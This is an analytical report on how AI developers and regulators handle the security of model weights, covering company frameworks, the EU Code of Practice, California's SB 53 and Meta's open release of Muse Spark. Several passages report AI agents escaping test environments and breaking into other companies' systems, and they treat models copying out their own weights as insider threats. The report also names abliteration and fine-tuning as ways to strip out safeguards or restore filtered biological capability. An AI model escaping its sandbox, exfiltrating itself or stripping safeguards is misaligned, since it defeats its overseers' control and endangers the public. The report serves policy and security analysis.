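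Cohere is right that information alone doesn't produce a weapon, but its complaint about comparisons was too sweeping even at the time. Amazon's framework, from the same month, describes studies that compare people who have a model with people who have only existing resources such as internet search. METR cites a finding by OpenAI that a version of one of its systems without safeguards was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A developer can doubt such findings and still set a threshold. If Cohere's models are harmless, they will never reach the threshold, and Cohere will have paid only for the tests.

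Cohere's rule for releasing a model, which it calls a "bright line", is that its tests must show "no significant regressions" from the models it has already launched. This rule works badly for dangerous abilities, though it is sensible for business software, where customers don't want an update that makes things worse. A new model could become much better at planning a biological attack without doing worse on any test Cohere runs. Such a model could pass, and because no test result would raise the required security, its weights would have the same protection as those of any other unreleased Cohere model.

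Cohere also reasons that misuse is less likely because its customers are businesses. It rates the likelihood that someone will use a model to write malware as "low in enterprise contexts", because employers control what staff may do with company tools. It accepts that the same model would have a different risk profile in a public chatbot. The low rating does not cover the risk after a theft, because the model would then be outside the enterprise context, with no employer to enforce an acceptable-use policy.

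In March 2026, Cohere's security page still called the framework the "first published version". In July, Cohere (2026) said it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the source of the Security Goal that xAI adopted. Cohere may therefore have written down more about the attackers it intends to defend against than appears in its framework.

### Weights on customers' machines

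Many of Cohere's customers don't want to send confidential documents to another company's servers, so Cohere lets them run its models on their own premises or in a private section of a cloud. It delivers the model in a container, a bundle of software with everything needed to run it. Protecting the customer's data this way means giving the customer a copy of the weights, a problem that the frameworks of Microsoft, Meta and xAI hardly address.

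Cohere says it has no access to the customer's computing infrastructure in these deployments, which is the main attraction for a bank. But this also means Cohere can't protect the weights by checking who logs in to the machine, spotting large transfers, or cutting off an administrator who behaves suspiciously. Cohere says it works with these customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring.

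The framework gives the delivered bundle some protection. Before significant releases, an independent firm tries to break into the containers, and Cohere supplies security fixes afterwards. These tests should find flaws that let an outsider in, but they may not help against the customer's own administrator. A computer needs the weights in usable form to run a model, so a person with full control of the computer can often copy them from its memory even if the stored files are encrypted. Special hardware can make this much harder, but Cohere doesn't promise that customers will use it.

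Cohere's list of risks includes model theft during data preparation, training and testing, but not during deployment, when the number of copies grows. If thirty customers ran the model privately, each would have its own administrators and security budget, and a thief would need to breach only the least secure one.

Some customers will have better security than Cohere. In May 2026, Cohere said in a Business Wire release that it had reached the "High" level of US government authorisation by inheriting the controls of Second Front, the company that hosts its models for federal agencies. This may refer to FedRAMP High, which RAND lists among its SL4 measures. But the authorisation applies to Second Front's environment, so it doesn't make the same weights any safer at a retailer or on Cohere's own training systems.

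Theft is hardly a concern for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Command A+, which Cohere advertises as open-source and calls its most powerful language model yet. The weakness matters for models that Cohere keeps proprietary but delivers privately. The Seoul commitment to cybersecurity for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" arguably still covers them, since selling a model privately to a bank doesn't make its weights public.

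### Weights that belong to another developer

Cloud providers also hold other companies' weights. Cohere's models run on both AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and AWS offers Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, its service for accessing models from many developers. Amazon's framework covers "frontier models developed by Amazon", and its G7 report concentrates on the Nova family. Microsoft's framework covers its own frontier models and other companies' models that it has substantially retrained. If either company merely hosts a model, its framework doesn't require it to rate the model's dangers or strengthen security in response.

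| Where the copy is | Who runs the machines | What protects the weights on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's model on AWS | Amazon | Amazon's framework and general security |
| Another developer's model on AWS or Azure | The cloud provider | The provider's general security, its contract with the developer, and the developer's framework if that extends to partners |
| Cohere's model in a private deployment | The customer or its cloud provider | The customer's security, its contract with Cohere, and Cohere's tests and updates |

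Hosted weights do benefit from the provider's ordinary controls. Amazon says that all the AI servers in its cloud run on Nitro, including those that answer customers' requests, so Nitro's barrier against Amazon's own operators should also protect Claude's weights. AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, has since written in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that a system called Bedrock Mantle provides "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". She didn't explain how it works or which attackers it should stop. Most of her statement, which announced the return of Claude Fable 5 to Bedrock, is about preventing customers from misusing the model.

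The developer can also apply its own security standard to weights held by another company. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025 required Anthropic to document how its more dangerous models would meet its security criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The criteria named several types of attacker, including organised criminals, terrorist groups, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. On paper, then, AWS could be holding Claude's weights to a standard that names types of attacker, while Amazon named none for its own Nova models in the same cloud.

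This arrangement makes sense in principle, because the developer knows best how dangerous its model is. But it works only if the developer has a strong policy and enough bargaining power to make a large cloud company follow it. Anthropic may have both. A small developer without a framework gets only the protection its contract provides. Outsiders rarely see such contracts, so they usually can't tell who must report a theft, how quickly, or whether the developer may inspect the servers.

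Hosts also have a reason to make their own commitment. One provider may hold the weights of several leading developers, so a flaw in shared systems could expose all of them at once. Separate encryption keys for each developer would limit the damage, though an attacker could get around them through a flaw in the software that runs the models. No single developer can assess this combined risk, because each sees only its own part. Amazon and Microsoft could extend their frameworks to cover it by stating which attackers their hosting services should withstand, whoever made the model.

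### Naver's shift from models to services

Naver, a South Korean company whose services include search and shopping, develops the HyperCLOVA X family of language models. Its first framework (Naver, 2024), published before most other signatories had one, addressed dangerous models but not model theft.

Under that version, Naver aimed to assess its most advanced systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator. For misuse, it sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. It would withhold a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards, and would never deploy a special-purpose one with the same need. Other special-purpose systems would be open "only to authorized users". This last rule covers who may use a deployed system, which doesn't require a copy of the weights, and does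 not address theft of the weights.

Naver would not have released the example model until it had added safeguards. As at Amazon, the weights would have stayed on the company's servers in the meantime, and Naver didn't even promise extra security for them.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, has replaced the first version, which Naver now calls a beta. The new version still contains nothing about weights, theft or security levels. It focuses on services because, Naver reasons, one service may now combine several models, some from outside Naver, and the same model can be harmless in one product and risky in another.

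Naver sorts risks by whom they affect (users, the rest of society or the AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). It then decides how much care each service needs. If a service is in an area that South Korean law treats as high-impact and its possible effect is large, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. For a narrow, low-impact service, Naver takes basic measures suited to the context and makes improvements after launch. An AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026, supports the teams that do this work, and the board of directors makes the final decisions.

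Naver's revised framework says less about models than the old one did. It drops the quarterly assessments, the sixfold trigger and the explicit instruction to withhold risky systems, and it no longer mentions biological weapons or loss of control. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported the change as an expansion from technical models to services and users. METR counted Naver among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but based this on the old version.

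Service-level checks are useful for a company that puts AI into shopping and search, because they would catch problems that a test of the model alone misses, such as a shopping assistant that spends a user's money by mistake. They help very little with the example model, which isn't part of any service yet. Naver still tells teams to follow the framework when they develop models, and the "life and physical safety" category is broad enough to include a biological attack. But the assessment covers how a service will affect people, and a stolen model would cause harm outside Naver's services.

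Naver probably protects its weights in practice. It has SOC reports and an ISO 27001 certificate, valid until September 2027, that covers the development and operation of all its services. These suggest an orderly security programme and put Naver in roughly the same position as Cohere, except that Cohere also mentions unreleased weights. But neither version of Naver's framework explains how it keeps its Seoul promise to secure unreleased weights.

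### The remaining eight signatories

METR counts frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. According to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published none by December 2025: Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, Inflection AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. That was ten months after the February 2025 deadline, although MiniMax and 01.AI had joined later than the others. Mistral's absence is notable because RAND's second, more doubtful case of an irreversible leak involved one of its models.

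IBM and Samsung had each published a document, but METR didn't count either among the frameworks. IBM's summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks. Samsung's was a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product instead of a remote server. Each customer's device holds a copy of the model's weights, so the developer can't rely on keeping the files inside its own buildings. These models are also much smaller than the ones the Seoul commitments mainly address.

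## What laws now require of these commitments

The Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, but the European Union and California have since turned parts of them into law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adequately protect those models, regardless of what they promised before. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

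The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest ones cover models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. The developer of such a model must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is hardly more precise than the Seoul commitments' "robust", so independent experts spent nine months drafting a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

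### The EU Code's Security Goal

The Code's rules on weights are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. Signatories commit to enough cybersecurity to keep the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised access "acceptable" throughout a model's life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

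A signatory first writes a Security Goal specifying the attackers it intends to stop. These must include at least outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The glossary describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

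Apart from the currency, these are the numbers RAND uses for SL3. Like RAND's, the Code's definition of insiders includes disgruntled employees and planted industrial spies, but it adds accidental leaks and AI models that copy out their own weights. The Code doesn't mention SL3, but a signatory's Goal should be about as ambitious.

The Code doesn't list states as attackers, so each developer decides whether a foreign intelligence service is an "expected" attacker. A company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that no state wants to steal it.

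RAND's report is named only in the rules for the Model Report, which developers must give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. In the Model Report, signatories explain how their measures meet the Goal and how far those measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report. A developer can therefore comply without adopting RAND's levels.

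### The controls the Code expects

The Code's list of controls is much more specific than what Meta, Nvidia or xAI have published. The most important ones for weights are these:

| Aim | Expected measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Know where every copy is | A secure register of all devices and places that store weights | How the company finds copies that nobody registered |
| Prevent copying to outside devices | Access controls, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage | Whether anything blocks the transfer before someone reads the alert |
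| Protect stored and travelling files | 256-bit encryption, with the keys on a dedicated security chip | What people can do whose work requires decrypted weights |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing, meaning hardware that shields data while a program is using it | When it is necessary, since the Code requires it only "as appropriate" |
| Harden the software that reaches the weights | Security reviews, limits on how fast data comes out, and a check of who has access at least every six months | The maximum speed |
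| Limit insiders | Background checks, and a limit on how many people can bypass the hardened software | The maximum number of people |

The measures against insiders also apply to the models themselves. A developer should run its models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) so that the models can't copy themselves elsewhere.

Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if they justify the replacement in the Model Report. This flexibility is sensible because data centres differ. Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. A partly trained model with few capabilities doesn't need full protection, but this staged approach is harder to assess because the Code doesn't specify when all the measures must be in place.

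The testing requirements are even looser. Developers should hire people to attempt break-ins frequently, but only "as appropriate" to the risk. They need regular outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and they judge that themselves. A company as large as Amazon or Microsoft could easily conclude that it has enough experts.

For Microsoft, the Code may matter most for models it rates low or medium, which get only the company's baseline security. The Code sets out the attackers that developers must at least guard against, and this minimum applies to every model with systemic risk that isn't exempt. If Microsoft rates such a model medium, its baseline security should already be able to stop a ten-person team, unless Microsoft can argue that the model is at too early a stage.

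### What happens if security falls short

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all promise some response to unacceptable risk, but none clearly states that poor weight security alone would trigger it. Under the Code, by contrast, signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, including those from theft.

METR found no condition for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere and xAI. All three have signed the chapter, which commits them to such a condition for any model with systemic risk. Each company still sets its own standard for what is acceptable, but it must justify its decision to the AI Office.

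The Code also makes it harder to count refusals or filters as protection against theft, because its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. A signatory assessing the danger if the example model were stolen should therefore assume that the thief would have a version that answers every question.

The AI Office might not learn the details of how these weights are protected until months after they became worth stealing, unless it asked for them sooner. A developer has to submit the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. It wouldn't have to submit one for the example model, which is unreleased. It would already have had to notify the Commission that it was developing such a model and give the AI Office its framework, but the framework only has to describe security at a high level.

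A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration of model weights, within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

By September 2026, Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft were on the European Commission's list of companies that had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it had announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, but its commitment on weights is the same as Microsoft's. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Nvidia, G42, Naver and Magic weren't on the list either, though they may not have refused to sign.

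Signing the Code has little effect on weight security if the company has no model with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to these duties. Cohere may not be one of them, in which case its signature alone wouldn't require a Security Goal. The same applies to IBM and Mistral, which signed the Code although METR had counted no framework from either company by December 2025.

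Meta declined to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't follow the Code must demonstrate compliance through other means. Meta doesn't have to write a Security Goal or justify each departure from the Code's list, but it has to convince the AI Office that its protection is adequate. Its published framework wouldn't help much, since it specifies no attackers to defend against and commits Meta to protecting critical models only as far as is "commercially practicable".

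The AI Office may still use the Code to judge compliance. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, infers from those requests that the Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

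### California's SB 53 and the states that follow

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for its frontier models. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

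The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily exceed the revenue limit, so whether the duty applies to them depends on how much computation they use to train their models. A start-up such as Magic would probably be exempt because its revenue is too low, even if its model were very dangerous.

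California's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

California's rule on reporting theft is also much narrower than the EU's. Under SB 53, the exfiltration of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied the example model and spent a year preparing an attack, the theft alone wouldn't meet that definition during that year, when a warning would be most useful.

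New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it makes large developers publish how they manage severe risks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. If auditors may look inside a company, they could compare its promises about access with the list of people who can actually copy the weights, which could do more for weight security than another published description.

### Describing security and achieving it

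California mainly requires developers to describe their security, whereas the EU requires them to reach a certain standard:

| Rules | What the developer writes down | What it must achieve | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for a company that follows the Code | A Security Goal, its measures, and how they meet the Goal | Acceptable risk from theft, with protection against at least a ten-person criminal team and insiders | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
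| AI Act, for a company that doesn't | Whatever shows that it complies | Adequate cybersecurity | The same |
| SB 53 | Its practices for securing unreleased weights | Whatever its own framework promises | $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer wrote in its framework that it protects weights with passwords and reviews the list of users once a year. In California, it would comply with this part of the law as long as it did both. In the EU, the AI Office could find this protection inadequate and order the developer to improve it. The fines also differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum would be €600 million.

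SB 53 still gives legal force to promises that companies could previously ignore. If xAI failed to encrypt its weights as promised, the Attorney General could act. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that exceeds a specific limit it set on access breaks the law, while a commitment to "heightened" controls is hard to violate.

Meta switched to "heightened" controls in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. It may have had other reasons, such as the difficulty of developing a model with so few people, but a lawyer defending Meta's framework in court would prefer the new wording. Legislators could reduce the incentive to choose wording that is easier to defend by setting a minimum standard, as the Code does for the attackers that developers must guard against.

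### How the laws have changed the frameworks

Microsoft's February 2026 revision shows that a law can change the risks and deadlines in a framework without changing its security much. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, which complete the four systemic risks that the Code tells developers to consider, and its new deadlines for reviews and publication match the schedule in SB 53. Microsoft hardly changed the security requirements, although the Code had set out a long list of controls seven months earlier.

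xAI's revision of June 2026 went further. Besides the Security Goal, xAI took its "risk tiers" from the Code, along with the rule that a model may proceed only if its risks are acceptable. xAI's list of attackers also follows the Code's closely. If xAI uses the Code's definitions, its "insider threats" include models that copy themselves, and its "sophisticated non-state actors" are at least as capable as the Code's ten professionals. That gives outsiders a better idea of the Goal than xAI's own outline does.

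In the same revision, xAI dropped its claim to stop any motivated non-state thief. The Code may also be part of the reason for this, since under the Code a company only has to set a goal and choose measures to meet it. xAI has to explain to the AI Office how its measures meet its goal, but it may leave sensitive details out of anything it publishes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler.

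Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how AI developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked what access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release. Companies must answer such formal requests. If one doesn't, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

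It isn't clear which companies had to answer the questions about theft. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and said the Commission was already in close contact with others. Euractiv reported that the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described them as covering safety and security too. In October, Virkkunen identified OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She didn't mention Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI.

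By 9 November all the companies had replied and the Commission was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Three days earlier it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. Such incidents can happen without anyone stealing weights, but a sandbox that lets an agent reach the internet might also let a model send out its own weights.

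Virkkunen's remarks also show how much the reporting duty depends on the companies. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had received reports but learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The five-day deadline for reporting a theft also depends on the developer, since it starts only when the developer notices the theft.

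She described requests for information as the first step and investigations as a possible next one. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still led with the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office has said it still prefers technical discussions with developers, so it may get a company to tighten its weight security without the public hearing about it. Such discussions require skilled staff, and when the Code came out, the chairs of its safety and security chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

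After the incidents, Euronews (2026) asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. If its duties began only when a model went on the market, the Act wouldn't protect the example model at all. The Code's drafters clearly took the broader view, since the chapter covers development before release and lists separate controls for unreleased weights. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed that text, so they would find it awkward to argue for the narrow reading. Meta, which didn't sign it, could do so more easily.

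## What publishing weights does to a security commitment

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to protect them from theft. On 15 October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, a version of a model that it had previously offered only through its own products and API. Anyone can now download the weights, and Meta can't take them back (*Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*, The Indian Express).

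Publication and theft have much the same result for someone who wants to misuse a model, but only publication is the developer's decision. Until it publishes, the developer can test the model, train it further, publish a weaker version or keep it closed, and a theft takes these options away. Weights that a company plans to publish soon are therefore still worth guarding, because further tests might show that it shouldn't publish them.

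Meta lost these options with its first LLaMA model, the clearer of RAND's two cases of an irreversible leak. It announced the model in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files where anyone could download them. Limits on which employees can reach the weights, the main control in several of today's frameworks, would not have helped, because people outside Meta already had copies. Meta could have prevented the leak by keeping the files on its own servers and letting the researchers use the model there.

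### How Muse Spark went from closed to open

Meta published the later Llama models itself, so developers were surprised when it released Muse Spark in April 2026 without the weights. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. In its safety report, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for deployment "within Meta AI", the company's own assistant, but that judgment didn't cover releasing the weights.

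In July, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high-risk tier before safeguards were applied. Meta rates three areas of risk, and the model stayed in the lowest tier for loss of control, so the high rating must have been for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or both. Meta released 1.1 as a closed model after judging that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

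The next version, Muse Spark 1.2, was also closed at first, according to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. On 10 August Meta published a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists it as having 29.6 billion weights and a permissive licence. Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026) that Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark and designed it to run on a laptop.

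On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 too, within "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). The release, Muse Spark Open, came a little over nine weeks later. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, described it as Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training for use outside the controls of Meta's own services. Meta therefore kept its promise in substance, but the downloadable version differs slightly from the one it had been selling. Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder, remain closed.

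### What is left to protect

Once weights are public, they no longer need to be kept secret, but they still need to be protected from tampering. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026), developers can get Muse Spark Open from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Someone who secretly replaced the files on one of these sites could plant hidden behaviour in a model that thousands of companies then install.

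A developer can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different one. Users compute the hash of the file they downloaded and compare it with the developer's. The check works only if the developer publishes the hash somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The concern is realistic because AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. CBS News didn't report that the agents altered any models.

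The developer also has to protect the versions it hasn't published:

| Unpublished version | Why the developer has it | What a thief would gain after the open release |
|---|---|---|
| The version on the developer's own service | It serves customers | Little, unless it is more capable |
| The raw model before safety training | Later versions start from it | A model without trained refusals, and a good starting point for other training |
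| A version trained never to refuse | Testers use it to find dangerous abilities | A ready-made model without refusals |
| A version trained in a dangerous subject | Testers use it to estimate the most the model could do | Possibly a more dangerous model than any public one |
| The successor, still in training | It is the next product | Everything the developer has added since |

Planning to publish a model's weights can lead Meta to train a version of the model in a dangerous subject. If Meta considers publishing, it promises "domain-specific capability training" to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do. This is the right test, because outsiders could attempt the same training. But Meta might deliberately make a model as good as possible at, say, the biology relevant to weapons. Anyone who stole that version would not need the training material and expertise that outsiders would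 need to make their own. Meta has no separate rule for storing or deleting such versions. It could limit the danger by keeping them on an isolated system and deleting them after the tests.

### What "unreleased" excludes

The Seoul commitments and California's SB 53 cover only unreleased weights. This is sensible, since nobody can steal what is free.

"Unreleased model weights" is better read as weights that haven't been published, whether or not the model is on the market. Muse Spark's weights were therefore covered from April to October, even though the public could use the model. The word "unreleased" could cause confusion because companies also "release" models without publishing the weights. Meta calls this a closed release and uses "open release" for publication. If the phrase meant the weights of models that aren't on the market yet, the commitment would end when a closed model went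 on sale, just as the developer copied its weights to many more machines.

Publishing one version also shouldn't affect the commitment to protect the others. The versions in the table above all remain unreleased after an open release, including those without refusals. Neither text covers tampering with published files. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they prevent unauthorised modification of unreleased weights, so a framework can satisfy that requirement without mentioning hashes or altered downloads.

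Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer's duty to secure a model ends when it publishes the weights. Since the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, a developer might argue that publishing the safest version ended its duty to secure all of them. That would defeat the purpose of the commitment, because an unpublished version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests could still do harm if stolen.

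The Code exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can download, so companies don't have to guard weights that a thief has no reason to want. But it is often unclear which of two models is less capable. In results that Arab 48 relayed from Meta's own table, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Muse Spark Open scored higher on a test of choosing and using tools. For weight security, the comparison should be based on dangerous abilities, because a closed model that writes worse code than Kimi K3 is still worth stealing if it knows more about growing pathogens.

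The exemption will cover more closed models as open ones improve. A company that had to protect a model fully in January could be free to relax that model's security in October because another company had published a better model.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't end the developer's other duties under the AI Act. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explained that the Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk still has to assess and reduce its risks, although it has to take most of the useful measures before publication.

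### How Meta tests a model it intends to publish

Meta tests a model more rigorously if it plans to publish the weights, because outsiders will then be able to retrain it. In its cyberattack tests, Meta gives a model tools and supporting software if it will be offered through an ordinary API, and also fine-tunes it for the task if it is intended for open release. This can change the model's rating. For example, a model might solve 65 percent of the simple hacking exercises with tools alone and 80 percent after fine-tuning. Meta's threshold for a provisional high rating is 75 percent in any category, so the model would reach it only if Meta planned an open release. This approach makes sense for deciding how to release a model, but not for deciding how well to guard it against thieves, because they could fine-tune it too.

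Meta is less precise about how strong an open model's safeguards must be. Its refusal targets for biology are only illustrative, and it gives no figure for how much retraining a safeguard should withstand, such as a number of examples or hours of computing. Even a model that refused every test question could answer them all after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

Muse Spark Open is a difficult case for this reason. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high before safeguards, and version 1.2, the basis for the open model, is probably at least as capable. Mint reported that Meta gave the open model extra safety training because people can modify it and run it independently, and that Meta said the model passed release criteria based on its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". That framework may be the Advanced AI Scaling Framework under a new name or a successor to it.

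Meta could have concluded that the open model was safe enough because the company had removed dangerous knowledge, found that the safeguards survived retraining, or decided that the model added little to what other open models already offered. The reason matters because knowledge missing from the weights is harder to restore than knowledge the model has but refuses to share. Version 2 of Meta's framework requires the company to update a model's safety report promptly when the model moves from a closed to an open release, and that update should give Meta's reason and the evidence for it.

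### How well safeguards survive retraining

Refusals are the weakest safeguard for an open model because the weights still contain the knowledge the model refuses to share. CBS News mentions "abliteration", a technique that finds the internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. New York University professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless". His description is too strong for careless users who never alter the model, but fairly accurate for determined ones.

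Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is nothing to uncover. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) tested this approach on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers had excluded data on viruses that infect humans. The researchers fine-tuned a version with 7 billion weights on a small set of related viruses, and it soon became better at modelling the excluded type as well. Restoring the ability they were looking for took 50 fine-tuning steps and less than an hour on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip.

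The researchers also used probing, which reads information from a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They found that some of the dangerous knowledge had never fully disappeared. Their tests covered predicting viral genomes, how mutations affect a virus's fitness, and how well a virus causes disease.

The experiment shows that filtering can be overcome at little cost when closely related data is easy to find. It doesn't show that someone could build a virus with the resulting model, since predicting a sequence is only a small part of that work. Filtering may also work better in chatbots, because someone who wants to teach a chatbot the practical tricks of growing a pathogen first has to find documents that contain them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has shown promise in language models.

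The cost doesn't carry over directly to Muse Spark Open either, because that model has more than a hundred times as many weights as the one in the experiment. Fine-tuning it would take many chips, or methods that adjust only a small part of the model. That is a real obstacle for an individual but a much smaller one for a well-funded group. Only one group has to succeed, because it can then upload the altered weights for people who lack the chips or the skill. A safeguard in an open model therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the altered weights, for as long as the model remains useful.

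### A rating that is out of date a year later

A model can become more dangerous after publication even though its weights stay the same. Suppose a developer tests a model by asking groups of science graduates to complete a harmless exercise that resembles the steps of making a known weapon. Ten in 100 succeed without the model, and 13 in 100 succeed with it after the developer has fine-tuned it and given it the best available tools. The developer decides the difference isn't material, rates the model's risk as moderate and publishes the weights.

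Over the next year, programmers release free software that lets the model plan long projects and check its own work. Someone fine-tunes the model on newly published laboratory protocols, and users learn to combine it with a specialised biology program. The developer repeats the exercise with all of these, and now 35 in 100 succeed. The model has become a material factor, so by Meta's definition it should be rated high.

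If the model were closed, the developer could add filters, restrict the biology features to approved laboratories, move the weights to a more secure system or withdraw the model. With the published model, it can warn people and stop offering the download on its own site, but existing copies will keep working.

When Meta tests a model, it takes into account the tools "in the current ecosystem", meaning those that exist at the time of the test. Microsoft screens models every six months, partly to catch later improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It also gives adding the ability to fine-tune a deployed model as an example of a change that calls for another in-depth assessment. These checks would detect the rise from 13 to 35, but if the model had already been published, it would be too late to affect who has the weights.

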